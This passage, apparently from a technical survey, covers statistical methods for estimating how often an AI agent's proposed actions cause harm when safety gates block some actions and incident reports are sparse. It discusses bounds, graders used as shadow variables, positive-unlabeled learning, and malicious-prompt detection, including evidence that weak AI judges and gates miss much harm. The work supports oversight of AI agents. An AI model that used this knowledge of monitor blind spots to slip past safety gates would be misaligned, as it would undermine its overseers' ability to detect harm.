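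| Blocked actions are at most this many times as dangerous | Harmful share of blocked actions, at most | Rate of harm over all proposals, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.095% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.545% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 10.045% |

A value of Γ that seems cautious can still be too small. Among the look-alike requests without a stored context, 1.9 percent of executed requests and 40 percent of blocked requests are harmful, so the rate is 21 times as high among blocked requests. An analyst who chose Γ = 10 would conclude that the overall harm rate is at most about 10 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

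It may be easier to work backward from the decision. Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loans at a large Australian bank, where an analysis that ignored hidden information suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how strong the hidden selection would have to be for this gap to disappear, and called this the "breakdown" level. Suppose the company with log A would remove the gate if the harm rate without it were at most 0.1 percent. The breakdown value of Γ is then 11. A gate that recognizes danger at all well could easily have a Γ above 11, so log A gives the company little reason to remove it.

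Other methods assume a limit on how much hidden information can change the odds that a case gets an outcome. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) judges whether such a limit is plausible by informal comparison with factors that the data do contain. An analyst could, for instance, measure how much leaving out a recorded feature changes the estimated odds of being blocked. Rambachan and colleagues note that such limits are hard to reason about when people made the decisions. The comparison also assumes that the hidden factor is no stronger than the recorded ones, which is doubtful for a gate with its own attack detector, because the detector's verdict may matter more than everything in the log.

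### Comparing reviewers of different strictness

A log is more informative if cases were assigned to reviewers at random. Suppose a company sends each proposal at random to one of two reviewers. The lenient one gets 10,000 proposals and blocks 5 percent of them, and 300 of the allowed proposals cause harm. The strict one also gets 10,000 and blocks 20 percent, and 100 of the allowed proposals cause harm. The Manski bounds on the rate of harm are 3 to 8 percent for the lenient reviewer's proposals and 1 to 21 percent for the strict reviewer's. Because the assignment was random, both sets have the same underlying rate, apart from sampling error, so it must lie in both ranges, between 3 and 8 percent. If the log didn't record who reviewed each proposal, the analyst could only pool the data, which would give a range of 2 to 14.5 percent.

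In this example the strict reviewer's data add nothing to the lenient reviewer's. That always happens when the strict reviewer blocks everything the lenient one would block. The strict reviewer's data can help only if the strict reviewer allows some actions that the lenient one would block. Suppose instead that only 100 of the actions the lenient reviewer allows cause harm, while the strict reviewer blocks mostly harmless actions and allows 400 harmful ones. The ranges are then 1 to 6 percent and 4 to 24 percent, so the true rate must lie between 4 and 6 percent. Manski gives a similar example in which data from three clinicians put a survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. Together they imply a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and the first clinician's range, though the narrowest, sets neither limit.

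Economists call the reviewer's identity an *instrumental variable* here, because it affects which outcomes the log contains but not whether an action is harmful. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that the narrowest possible range for the harm rate at each x runs from the highest of the reviewers' lower limits to the lowest of their upper limits. They also derive a formula that gives a single rate if we further assume, roughly, that there is no link between how hidden information affects reviewers' decisions and how it affects harm. With two reviewers, the formula divides the difference in recorded harm by the difference in the share of actions allowed. In the first example that is (3 − 1)/(95 − 80), or 13.3 percent, which is outside the range of 3 to 8 percent, so the further assumption must be false. If the strict reviewer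 blocks everything the lenient one does, 13.3 percent is the rate of harm among the actions that only the strict reviewer blocks.

Chen, Li and Mao tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained to do well across the whole range were more accurate than those trained with the exact formula, even in simulations where the formula's assumption held. They suggest the formula is less stable because it divides one estimate by another.

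*Contraction*, an earlier method that Lakkaraju and colleagues used in their study of bail, also relies on differences in strictness. The analyst starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-maker allowed and has a new classifier reject the riskiest until its total rejection rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker. The analyst then counts the bad outcomes among the remaining cases. In the first example, the classifier would reject 1,500 of the lenient reviewer's 9,500 executed actions. If 60 of the remaining 8,000 had caused harm, the classifier would seem to do better than the strict reviewer, who allowed 100 harmful actions. But the analyst is assuming that the classifier would also have blocked the 500 actions that the lenient reviewer blocked. If it would have allowed 100 of them, it could have let through as many as 160 harmful actions. Rambachan and colleagues describe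 contraction as returning a single point from a range of possible values.

All of these methods need the assignment of actions to reviewers to be effectively random. If one reviewer works nights, when attacks are more common, the reviewers' ranges describe different populations. This sometimes shows up in the data as ranges that don't overlap. The reviewers must also affect outcomes only by allowing or blocking actions. A reviewer who edits an action before approving it changes its risk. Automated gates meet these conditions more easily than people do, for instance when a company tests a new version of its gate on a random share of sessions. Comparing reviewers doesn't help with actions that all of them block.

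### Using a second measurement of harm

The log may also contain something related to harm for every proposal, including the blocked ones. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) describes a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which some teachers did not return their assessments. Whether a teacher replied may have depended on what the assessment would have been, in which case the data were missing not at random (MNAR). But the researchers had a parent's report for every child. That report was probably related to the teacher's assessment. Among children whose teachers would have given the same assessment, it was probably unrelated to whether the teacher replied.

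Miao and colleagues call such a measurement a *shadow variable*. If S is the measurement, it must satisfy two conditions:

- S is related to Y among cases with the same x.
- S is independent of R among cases with the same x and the same Y.

Suppose an AI model grades every proposed action as harmful or harmless. In log A the analyst can compare its verdicts with the outcomes of executed actions, and finds that the grader flags 80 percent of the harmful ones and 2 percent of the harmless ones. It also flags 5.9 percent of the blocked actions. If q is the harmful share of blocked actions, and if the grader makes errors at the same rates on them, then

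0.059 = 0.80 × q + 0.02 × (1 − q),

so q = (0.059 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05. About 5,000 of the 100,000 blocked actions would have been harmful. Adding the 450 recorded harms gives an overall rate of 0.545 percent, where the Manski bounds allowed anything from 0.045 to 10.045 percent. The grader makes many mistakes, but the calculation corrects for them as long as their rates are the same for executed and blocked actions. With only 450 known harmful actions, chance errors in the 80 percent figure would move q between roughly 4.8 and 5.2 percent.

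Epidemiologists have used this formula since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests in which one language model grades another's answers. Miao and colleagues add the conditions under which it works when labels are MNAR. Harm may affect the chance of being blocked in any way, provided that, given harm, the grader's verdict is independent of blocking. A yes-or-no shadow variable is then enough to identify the rate of a yes-or-no outcome.

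Rambachan and colleagues instead assume that a second measurement agrees with the true outcome equally often in recorded and unrecorded cases. The grader judges about 98 percent of executed actions correctly, so under this assumption the harmful share of blocked actions is within 2 percentage points of the flagged share, or between 3.9 and 7.9 percent. But the agreement rate depends on how common harm is. A grader that misses 20 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones will agree with the truth less often where more actions are harmful. In this example, those error rates imply about 97 percent agreement on blocked actions.

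### When the grader and the gate are not independent

The calculation fails if the gate used the grader's verdict. Suppose the gate blocks 90 percent of the actions that the grader flags and 5 percent of the others, and 0.5 percent of all proposals are harmful. Most of the harmful actions that still run are ones the grader missed, so the grader seems to flag only 30 percent of harmful actions when it actually flags 80 percent. The formula then gives 103 percent as the share of blocked actions that are harmful, when the correct share is 5.2 percent. An analyst would notice that this result is impossible, but weaker dependence would produce a believable wrong number. Treating the verdict as part of x solves the problem here. Given the verdict, the gate's decision doesn't depend on harm, so the data are MAR and inverse-probability weighting gives the right answer.

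Even if the gate had no access to the verdict, the grader may make different errors on blocked actions. Harmless actions that a gate blocks probably look more suspicious than other harmless actions. If the grader flags 4 percent of them instead of 2 percent, q is 2.5 percent, half the estimate. Harmful actions that a gate catches may also be more blatant than those it misses. If the grader flags 95 percent of them, q is 4.2 percent. In both cases, the estimate overstates how dangerous blocked actions are. If the gate is better than the grader at spotting subtle attacks, the estimate is too low. For example, if the grader flags only 40 percent of blocked harmful actions, q is 10.3 percent.

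Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the bias that arises when analysts measure a judge's error rates on one AI model's answers and apply them to another's. This bias is proportional to 1/J, where J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For the grader in the example, the corresponding figure is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test for language models, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Measuring error rates on executed actions and applying them to blocked ones carries the same risk.

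A weak grader makes the problem worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI judges of agents that carry out transactions for customers and found that they recognized only about a fifth of known defect patterns. The paper estimates that when such a judge reports a defect rate of 10 percent, the true rate is between 29 and 56 percent, though it offers this range only as a rough illustration. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so there were no reported defects from which to estimate a corrected rate.

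### AI measurements as weak shadow variables

*On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2015) points out that a shadow variable with two values, like a grader's yes-or-no verdict, cannot in general identify a continuous outcome, such as the cost of an incident. The same is true of an outcome with three or more levels of severity, because each possible verdict supplies one equation and each level of severity adds an unknown.

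Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, keep the independence condition and accept a range when the measurement is too coarse to give a single answer. They call such a measurement a *weak shadow variable*. For each outcome y, the unknown is w(y), the odds that a case with that outcome has no label. The labeled data show how often each verdict occurs with each outcome. Multiplying these frequencies by w(y) and adding over outcomes must give how often each verdict occurs among unlabeled cases. The ends of the range are the lowest and highest average outcomes that satisfy these equations, and each can be found by linear programming, a standard optimization method. If several graders each meet the independence condition, the analyst can impose all their equations at once, which either narrows the range or leaves it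 unchanged.

They tested the method on 3,300 real customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Since every conversation had a rating, the researchers had to simulate which ratings would be missing. They gave language models descriptions of real people and asked how likely each person would be to leave a rating. They also had language models judge the conversations from different points of view and used these judgments as the weak shadow variables. Adding these variables narrowed the range for the average rating by about 89 percent, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average, a smaller error than that of any standard method they compared.

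Narrow, factual questions worked best. Asking whether the customer's problem was resolved, yes or no, gave ranges with an average width of 0.16 points. Prompts written from a service auditor's viewpoint gave narrower ranges than prompts that imitated the individual customer. Imitating the customer could make a judgment more informative about the rating, but also more likely to reflect traits that affect whether the customer leaves one. The independence condition held only approximately. Among conversations with the same true rating, the simulated chance of leaving a rating differed by up to 4.5 percentage points between verdicts.

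To allow for such departures, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong let the odds of a missing label vary with the verdict, within a limit that the analyst sets. Suppose that in log A, among actions with the same true outcome, the odds of being blocked for each verdict can range from half to twice the average. The harmful share of blocked actions is then between 2.2 and 8.3 percent instead of exactly 5 percent, and the overall rate is between 0.27 and 0.88 percent. This range is still far narrower than the Manski bounds.

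The equations, the sensitivity analysis and the advice to ask narrow questions, such as whether a command would change files outside the user's project, all apply unchanged to safety logs. However, the 89 percent figure is a poor guide to the gain to expect on a safety log. Customers decide whether to leave a rating for many reasons unrelated to how a grader reads the conversation, but a gate blocks actions because they look harmful, which is also what the grader is judging. This makes independence much harder to achieve. The graders in the experiment also read complete conversations even when the rating was missing, whereas a blocked action has no aftermath to read. A fair comparison would require the grader to judge executed actions from the proposal alone, which would probably make it less accurate. Rare outcomes are also untested, since only two of the 3,300 conversations had the lowest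 rating.

A small audit could test the most fragile part of the grader calculation. If the grader's error rates are the same for blocked actions, about 68 percent of the blocked actions it flagged are truly harmful. If it wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless blocked actions instead of 2 percent, only 34 percent of those it flagged are harmful. Running 50 of these flagged actions in an isolated copy of the company's systems would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases. Checking how many harmful actions the grader missed would take a much larger audit, because even under the original assumptions only about one in 94 of the unflagged blocked actions is harmful.

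## Learning from a few confirmed incidents and many unlabeled cases

The grader and weighting methods in the previous section need some actions known to be harmless. Log B has none. It contains 90 reported incidents and 899,910 unlabeled actions, 360 of which also caused harm.

Positive-unlabeled (PU) data like these are an extreme kind of MNAR data. If R = 1 means that an action has an incident report, then

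Pr(R = 1 | x, Y = 0) = 0 and Pr(R = 1 | x, Y = 1) = e(x),

where e(x) is the labeling propensity. Because safe actions have no chance of a label, ordinary inverse-probability weighting doesn't work. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, sort the possible causes of labeling in PU data into three classes:

- *Selected completely at random* (SCAR): e(x) is the same number, c, for every unsafe case.
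- *Selected at random* (SAR): e(x) varies, but only with recorded features.
- *Selected not at random*: the chance of a label depends on something more, such as damage that the log doesn't describe.

Nobody can report harm from an action that never ran, so blocked actions have a propensity of zero. PU methods can therefore estimate the risk of the 900,000 executed actions but not of the 100,000 that the gate blocked.

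The propensity is occasionally known. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of doctors who test both sick and healthy patients but store only the positive results. The propensity is then the share of patients they test. Similarly, a company that investigates a random fifth of its agent's actions and files only the harmful ones has SCAR data with c = 20 percent. When reports come from whoever happens to notice a problem, c is unknown.

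### From report rates to risk

Since safe actions never get a report, the chance of a report at x is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance that somebody reports it. Under SCAR this gives

Pr(R = 1 | x) = c × Pr(Y = 1 | x), so Pr(Y = 1 | x) = Pr(R = 1 | x) / c.

Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published this rule in 2008. The analyst trains an ordinary classifier to predict which actions have reports, treating all the others as safe, and then divides its output by c.

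Suppose that all 450 harms in log B come from two kinds of action. The agent deletes a database 2,500 times and causes harm in 50 of those cases, a risk of 2 percent. It emails outsiders 5,000 times and causes harm in 400 cases, a risk of 8 percent. If people report 20 percent of the harms from each, there are 10 reports about deletions and 80 about emails. The report rates are 0.4 and 1.6 percent, and dividing them by 0.2 gives the true risks.

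Some results don't depend on c. Bekker and Davis point out that dividing by a constant leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so emails rank as riskier than deletions whatever c is. Under SCAR, the reported harms are also a random sample of all harms. A rule that flags every email catches 80 of the 90 reported incidents, so it should catch about 89 percent of the unreported ones too. But the share of flagged emails that are harmful does depend on c, and so does the harm boundary. If the company accepts a risk of up to 5 percent, emails are acceptable only if c is at least 32 percent.

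### Why reports do not fix the amount of harm

Ninety reports are equally consistent with 450 harms, 20 percent of them reported, and with 900 harms, 10 percent of them reported. Assuming SCAR doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because doubling every risk and halving c leaves every report rate unchanged. The class prior therefore can't be identified, even from an unlimited log.

SCAR does set an upper limit, because no risk can exceed 100 percent. The report rate for emails is 1.6 percent, so c must be at least 1.6 percent, and the 90 reports can represent at most 90/0.016 = 5,625 harms. The Manski bounds would allow all 900,000 executed actions to be harmful. Still, a range from 90 to 5,625 is too wide for most decisions.

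Bekker and Davis list conditions that reduce the range to a single value. Here are the main ones, from strongest to weakest:

- *Separable classes*: safe and unsafe cases never share the same x.
- *Anchor region*: some recognizable part of the data contains only unsafe cases.
- *Irreducibility*: the distribution of safe cases is not a mixture that includes the distribution of unsafe ones.

In an anchor region every action is harmful, so the report rate there equals c. Irreducibility in effect requires kinds of action whose risk comes arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Bekker and colleagues observe that assuming any such condition means attributing as many missing labels as possible to under-reporting. In the example, this would give c = 1.6 percent and 5,625 harms, which is 12.5 times the true number, because the riskiest kind of action in the log causes harm only 8 percent of the time.

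Separability is rarely plausible for harm, because it fails whenever the outcome depends on luck or on context that the log doesn't store. For example, most drivers who run a red light don't crash. An anchor region is more plausible when the action is itself the harm, such as sending a customer's password to a stranger. Bekker and Davis give a similar example from web pages, where any page with a "buy" button is commercial. However, a careful gate blocks the most obviously harmful actions, so the log may contain very few of them. If 20 such actions had run and c were 20 percent, chance alone could produce anywhere from one to eight reports, and the estimated total could be anywhere from 1,800 harms down to 225. Irreducibility is a weaker condition, but it also fails if every kind of harm requires some bad luck. When these conditions fail but SCAR holds, an analyst with a large log will overestimate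 harm, which is usually safer than underestimating it.

Existing estimators are also too inaccurate to measure rare harm. Bekker and Davis compared nine of them on datasets where the class prior ranged from about 10 to 76 percent, and their average errors ranged from 8 to 37 percentage points. The errors would probably be smaller for a smaller prior, but even the lowest average error, 8 points, is 160 times the harm rate in log B.

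The same paper suggests labeling a small random sample to estimate the class prior. Hidden incidents are too rare for this to work on the whole of log B, but under SCAR a sample of emails is enough, because the reporting rate c is the same everywhere. The company could review what happened after 200 of the 4,920 emails without a report. It would find about 13 hidden harms, which implies about 320 among all 4,920. With the 80 reported harms, that makes 400, so c would be about 20 percent. Allowing for chance, c would be about 14 to 34 percent, and the log would contain roughly 260 to 640 harms, instead of 90 to 5,625.

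### When people report severe harm more often

SCAR is hard to defend when people choose what to report, because mild harm is more likely to go unreported, as minor traffic crashes are. Suppose harm from deletions is always severe and people report 90 percent of it, while harm from emails is always mild and people report 11.25 percent. There are still 90 reports and an overall reporting rate of 20 percent.

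| | Deletions | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Harmful | 50 (2%) | 400 (8%) |
| Reports if people report 20% of all harm | 10 | 80 |
| Estimated risk, dividing by 20% | 2% | 8% |
| Reports if severity drives reporting | 45 | 45 |
| Estimated risk, dividing by 20% | 9% | 4.5% |

With a harm limit of 5 percent, the estimates in the last row put both kinds of action on the wrong side of the limit and rank them incorrectly, even though the analyst used the correct average reporting rate.

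In this example the kind of action determines severity, so the data are SAR. Bekker and colleagues show how to train a classifier on such data if the propensities are known. A report with propensity e counts as 1/e unsafe actions. Of these, 1/e − 1 must be hidden among the unlabeled actions. The method treats all unlabeled actions as safe, so it corrects for the hidden ones by subtracting 1/e − 1 safe actions with the same features. Each report about an email then counts as 8.9 harmful emails, and each report about a deletion as 1.1 harmful deletions, which gives the correct totals of 400 and 50. On average, the training loss computed this way equals the loss that full labels would give. If the assumed propensities are too low, the classifier will overestimate how common harm is.

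The analyst usually doesn't know the propensities and can't infer them from the log alone. Bekker and Davis note that the data always fit the explanation that people report all harm and actions without a report are safe. To get around this, they assume that the propensity depends only on a few known features, so the analyst can split the data by those features and treat each group as SCAR. Each group needs something like its own anchor region, so the analyst would have to find deletions that always cause harm and emails that always do, with 45 reports of each kind to work from.

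The log may also fail to record severity or anything that predicts it. Risk can still be estimated if the propensity averaged over severity is known for each x, because dividing the report rate by that average gives the right risk. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) therefore goes too far, for estimating risk, in considering modeling impossible when labeling depends on variables missing from the data. However, the average cannot be worked out from the log, and it changes whenever the mix of severities changes. In the example, a new safeguard that prevented all 50 severe harms would halve the number of reports but reduce the number of harmful actions by only 11 percent.

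### Testing whether reporting is uniform

Under SCAR, reported harms have the same distribution of features as all harms. Teisseyre and colleagues built a test on this fact. Since the full set of harms is unknown, the analyst first has to approximate it. For log B, the procedure would be:

1. Choose a class prior, for example one that implies 450 harms.
2. Train a classifier to tell reported from unlabeled actions, and add the 360 unlabeled actions that it ranks highest to the 90 reported ones.
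3. Give artificial reports to a random fifth of these 450 actions, and measure how much the features of that fifth differ from those of the whole group. Repeat this 300 times.
4. Reject SCAR if the real reports differ from the group more than 95 percent of the artificial ones do.

The researchers tried four measures of difference and recommend summing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) over all features. With half of the positive examples labeled, the test using this measure kept false rejections within the intended 5 percent on all seven real datasets. When the chance of a label depended on one feature, the test detected the dependence in 24 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the dataset, and in 57 to 100 percent when the dependence was stronger. They consider a missed violation worse than a false rejection, because methods designed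 for SAR also work on SCAR data.

The test is poorly suited to rare harm. It requires the class prior, which can't be estimated from the reports, and overestimating the prior often led to false rejections. It also needs a classifier that can find the hidden harms. Suppose log B stores only the kind of action, and every harmful action is equally likely to be reported. The 360 highest-ranked unlabeled actions are then all emails, and only about one in 15 of them is harmful. The presumed harms are then 440 emails and 10 deletions. A random fifth of these would contain about two deletions, but the real reports contain all 10, so the test would reject SCAR even though SCAR is true. The test would work better on a log with more informative features, provided that harmful actions differ from safe ones in those features.

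A targeted audit would test this more directly. If severity drives reporting, a review of 200 unlabeled emails would find about 14 hidden harms, and a review of 200 unlabeled deletions would find one or none. The company could then conclude that people report most of the harm from deletions but little of the harm from emails.

### How many reports a learner needs

So far the aim has been to estimate risk. A learner can instead look for the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, and if some rule separates them perfectly, it can find that boundary without knowing how much harm goes unreported. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) studies a simple method from 2002. The learner starts with a fixed set of candidate rules, keeps those that flag every reported case, and picks the one among them that flags the fewest unlabeled cases.

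Suppose a command is harmful exactly when it deletes more than some unknown number of files, and the smallest reported incident deleted 130. Flagging every command that deletes at least 130 files covers all the reports. A lower threshold would also cover them but would flag more unlabeled commands, so the learner chooses 130. It then misses only the harmful commands that delete fewer than 130 files. If there are 90 reports and they are a random sample of all harms (SCAR), the learner misses one in 91 harms on average.

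The general result depends on the *VC dimension* d, which measures how flexible the candidate rules are: it is the largest number of cases that the rules can divide into safe and unsafe in every possible way. Linear rules on eight features have d = 9. Under SCAR, a learner that may misclassify at most a share ε of all cases needs about d/ε labeled cases and the same number of unlabeled ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no method can succeed with far fewer labeled cases in the worst case.

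In that worst case, the labeled class is common. By the same reasoning, learning takes fewer reports when harm is rare, because missed harms are a tiny part of all cases. Missing a tenth of the harms in log B means misclassifying 0.005 percent of executed actions. Keeping the error that low would take on the order of 10d reports and 20,000d unlabeled actions. Ninety reports would then be enough for a linear rule on about eight features, but far too few for a large neural network trained from scratch. The number of reports is the limit here, since the 900,000 executed actions would support a somewhat more complex rule.

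Under SAR the learner stays the same and still doesn't require the propensities, but it needs more reports, about d/(rε). Here r is the lowest ratio, across all kinds of harm, of a kind's share of reports to its share of harms. In the example, when reporting depends on severity, emails account for 50 percent of reports and 89 percent of harms, so r is 0.56 and the learner needs about 1.8 times as many reports. If nobody reports some kind of harm, r is zero and no number of reports is enough.

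Companies with few incidents may want to borrow reports from elsewhere, such as a public database, but some of those reports will describe situations that their own agent never encounters. Mansouri and Ben-David call this *positive covariate shift*, and prove that the number of cases a learner needs can then grow exponentially with the number of features, even for rules with d = 1. In their worst case, the features are scaled from 0 to 1, and the bound depends on the minimum distance between safe and unsafe cases. If that distance is 1, keeping the error below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 700 cases with 20 features, over 700,000 with 40, and almost 23 million with 50. Their algorithm first discards any borrowed report from a region where the learner has no unlabeled data of its own. It also needs an exponential number of cases, but these can be unlabeled.

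### When no rule is perfect

In the example of deletions and emails, no rule that sees only the kind of action can be perfect, since 92 percent of emails are harmless. Let α be the class prior. The error of a rule is the share of cases it flags wrongly plus the share it misses, and this can be rewritten as

error = share of all cases flagged + 2α × share of harms missed − α.

Under SCAR, the unlabeled cases give the first share and the reports give the second. The learner can therefore minimize the error if α is also known, because α determines how many false alarms to accept for each harm caught.

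Mansouri and Ben-David prove how much this costs. Suppose that all cases have the same x, and that the risk is either 0.05 percent or 99.95 percent. Every report and every unlabeled case is another copy of x, so the data are identical in both situations. The learner has to call x either safe or unsafe, and in one of the two situations it will be wrong 99.95 percent of the time, when the best rule is wrong 0.05 percent of the time. In general, no learner can guarantee an error below

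max(α, 1 − α) / min(α, 1 − α)

times that of the best available rule. The factor is tight, because with enough data a learner that doesn't know α can get arbitrarily close to it. For a class prior of 50 percent the factor is 1, so not knowing α costs nothing. For log B it is 0.9995/0.0005 = 1,999.

A guarantee with this factor is useless when harm is rare. If the best rule made nine mistakes on the 900,000 executed actions, the learner could make almost 18,000 and still meet the guarantee, while a rule that never flags anything makes 450. The guaranteed limit would be below 450 only if the best rule made less than one mistake in the whole log.

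However, the proof relies on a learner that can't rule out a harm rate of 99.95 percent, which any company could rule out for its own agent. Even a rough estimate of α helps a lot. Mansouri and Ben-David show that an exact estimate lowers the factor to 1. By their formula, if log B contains 450 harms, any estimate between 300 and 900 lowers the factor to 3 or less. The audit of 200 emails described earlier would come close to this. Guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, because an estimate of ten times the true number still gives a factor of 19, while the guarantee disappears if the estimate is half the true number. These results also allow for sampling error, and the sample sizes they formally require grow with d/ε². For an ε well below 0.05 percent, that means many millions of cases, so log B can't meet the guarantee in full.

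The error rate is a poor target for rare harm because it gives a missed harm the same weight as a false alarm. It ranks never flagging anything above flagging all 5,000 emails to catch 400 harms. If a missed harm is w times as bad as a false alarm, the same derivation replaces 2α with (1 + w)α. The class prior and the weight on missed harms then matter only through this product. A company that doesn't know whether a missed harm is as bad as 500 false alarms or 1,000 is uncertain about the product by about a factor of two, as is one that doesn't know whether its log contains 450 harms or 900.

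### Searching unlabeled traffic for attacks

When harm is rare, almost any unlabeled action can serve as an example of a safe one, but the harmful actions hidden among them are much harder to find. Some researchers look for these directly in the unlabeled data, assuming that they are unusual in a consistent way. Du's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), applies this idea to unfamiliar images and to false statements by language models.

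The theory comes from Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), starts with labeled examples of ordinary data and an unlabeled mixture of ordinary and unusual cases. In PU terms, the labeled class is "ordinary", the reverse of log B. SAL works in two steps:

1. Train a classifier on the ordinary data. For each unlabeled case, compute the gradient, which describes how the classifier's parameters would have to change to fit that case better. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most around the ordinary average, and mark the cases that lie far out in that direction as candidates.
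2. Train a second classifier to distinguish the candidates from the ordinary data.

Du and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, the first step makes few errors. On a standard image benchmark, SAL wrongly accepted 1.88 percent of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones, compared with 7.80 percent for the closest earlier method. But the proof requires the unlabeled mixture as a whole to differ enough from ordinary data, and this difference shrinks as unusual cases become rarer. When harmful actions are rare, even a low error rate can also produce candidates that are mostly harmless. The researchers suggest a threshold that about 5 percent of ordinary cases exceed. In log B, this would mark about 45,000 harmless actions and at most 450 harmful ones, so 99 percent of the candidates would be harmless.

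*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; revised 2026) uses a similar approach to detect malicious prompts to AI models that process both images and text. It finds the few directions in which the model's internal representations of unlabeled prompts vary most. It then treats prompts that lie far out in those directions as possible malicious prompts and trains a small neural network to distinguish them from the rest. In the main tests, 0.5 percent of the unlabeled prompts were malicious. VLMGuard's average AUROC over three tests was 0.948 with one open model, compared with 0.894 for GPT-5.4 when asked to judge the same prompts.

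The second step was important. In one test, six of the 1,281 unlabeled prompts were malicious. The first step marked 20 prompts, including five of the six malicious ones and 15 harmless ones. The final classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.920. Fang and colleagues explain that the first step also picks up harmless differences in phrasing, which the classifier learns to discount.

These results are promising, but the prompts came from public benchmarks, not real traffic. In two of the three tests, most of the malicious prompts may also have come from different sources than the harmless ones, although VLMGuard did nearly as well on a single benchmark that supplied both. The researchers also used 100 labeled prompts to choose settings such as the threshold, which a company with no labels couldn't do.

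The AUROC fell as malicious prompts became rarer, from 0.967 when they made up 10 percent of the unlabeled set to 0.882 when they made up 0.1 percent, which was a single prompt. Adding harmless prompts while keeping the number of malicious ones fixed also lowered the AUROC, from 0.978 with 100 harmless prompts to 0.920 with 1,275.

Part of the theory helps explain this. Let α now be the share of malicious prompts, Δ the distance between the average malicious and the average harmless representation, and σ the largest standard deviation within the two groups in any direction. The main direction of variation is sure to point roughly toward the malicious prompts if

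α(1 − α)Δ² ≥ 2σ².

When α is 0.5 percent, Δ must be at least 20 times σ. At log B's 0.05 percent, it must be at least 63 times σ, and the required distance grows without limit as α approaches zero. VLMGuard can work when this condition fails, partly because it uses several directions. But if traffic contains no malicious prompts, the main directions reflect things like length and style. The method will still mark any prompt that scores above its threshold, and the company could not tell from the unlabeled data that anything was wrong.

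Even a detector with a good AUROC raises many false alarms when harm is this rare. In one test, VLMGuard caught 74.5 percent of malicious prompts while flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. A detector with the same rates on the executed actions in log B would catch about 335 of the 450 harmful ones and flag about 9,000 harmless ones. Only one flagged action in 28 would be harmful, which is far too few for automatic blocking. But only one in 2,500 of all unlabeled actions is harmful, so searching the flagged actions would be a much better way to find unreported harm.

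## Learning the boundary from safe examples alone

Log C has no incidents. Suppose for now that an analyst has only its 899,550 safe actions and not the list of blocked ones. Learning theorists call learning from such data *positive-only learning*. "Positive" means "safe" here, so a false positive is an unsafe case that a rule clears, and a false negative is a safe case that it flags.

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, set up the problem as follows:

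- Cases come from an unknown distribution D, which covers everything the finished rule will have to judge.
- The true safe region is one of a known collection H of candidate regions.
- The learner sees n independent cases, all drawn from the part of D inside the true safe region.
- The error of the learner's answer is the share of all cases, safe and unsafe, that it gets wrong.

H is learnable if some learner can bring the error below any chosen ε, with any chosen confidence, using a sample size that doesn't depend on D or on which candidate is the true one. This is difficult because unsafe cases count toward the error but the learner never sees one, and a rule that labels every case safe fits every safe-only log perfectly.

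The VC dimension of H, the measure of flexibility from the previous section, is 2 for intervals on a line, because no interval can contain two points and leave out one between them. It is 3 for half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from examples of both classes, but not from safe examples alone.

### The closure rule

A candidate for the safe region is *consistent* if it contains every logged case. The *closure* of the log is the set of cases that lie in every consistent candidate. A cautious learner follows the closure rule, which clears the cases in the closure and flags all others. If the candidates are intervals, the closure runs from the smallest logged value to the largest. If they are half-planes, the closure is the smallest convex polygon that contains the logged points.

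If the true safe region is in H, the closure rule never clears an unsafe case. Every logged case is safe, so the true region contains them all and is one of the consistent candidates. A case in the closure lies in every consistent candidate, including the true region, so it is safe.

This argument doesn't use D, so the property still holds when the mix of cases changes after deployment. As long as the assumption is true, the only mistake the rule can make is to flag safe cases. It may flag too many, but an analyst can measure this by holding back part of the log and counting how many of those cases the rule flags.

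### When the true region is not a candidate

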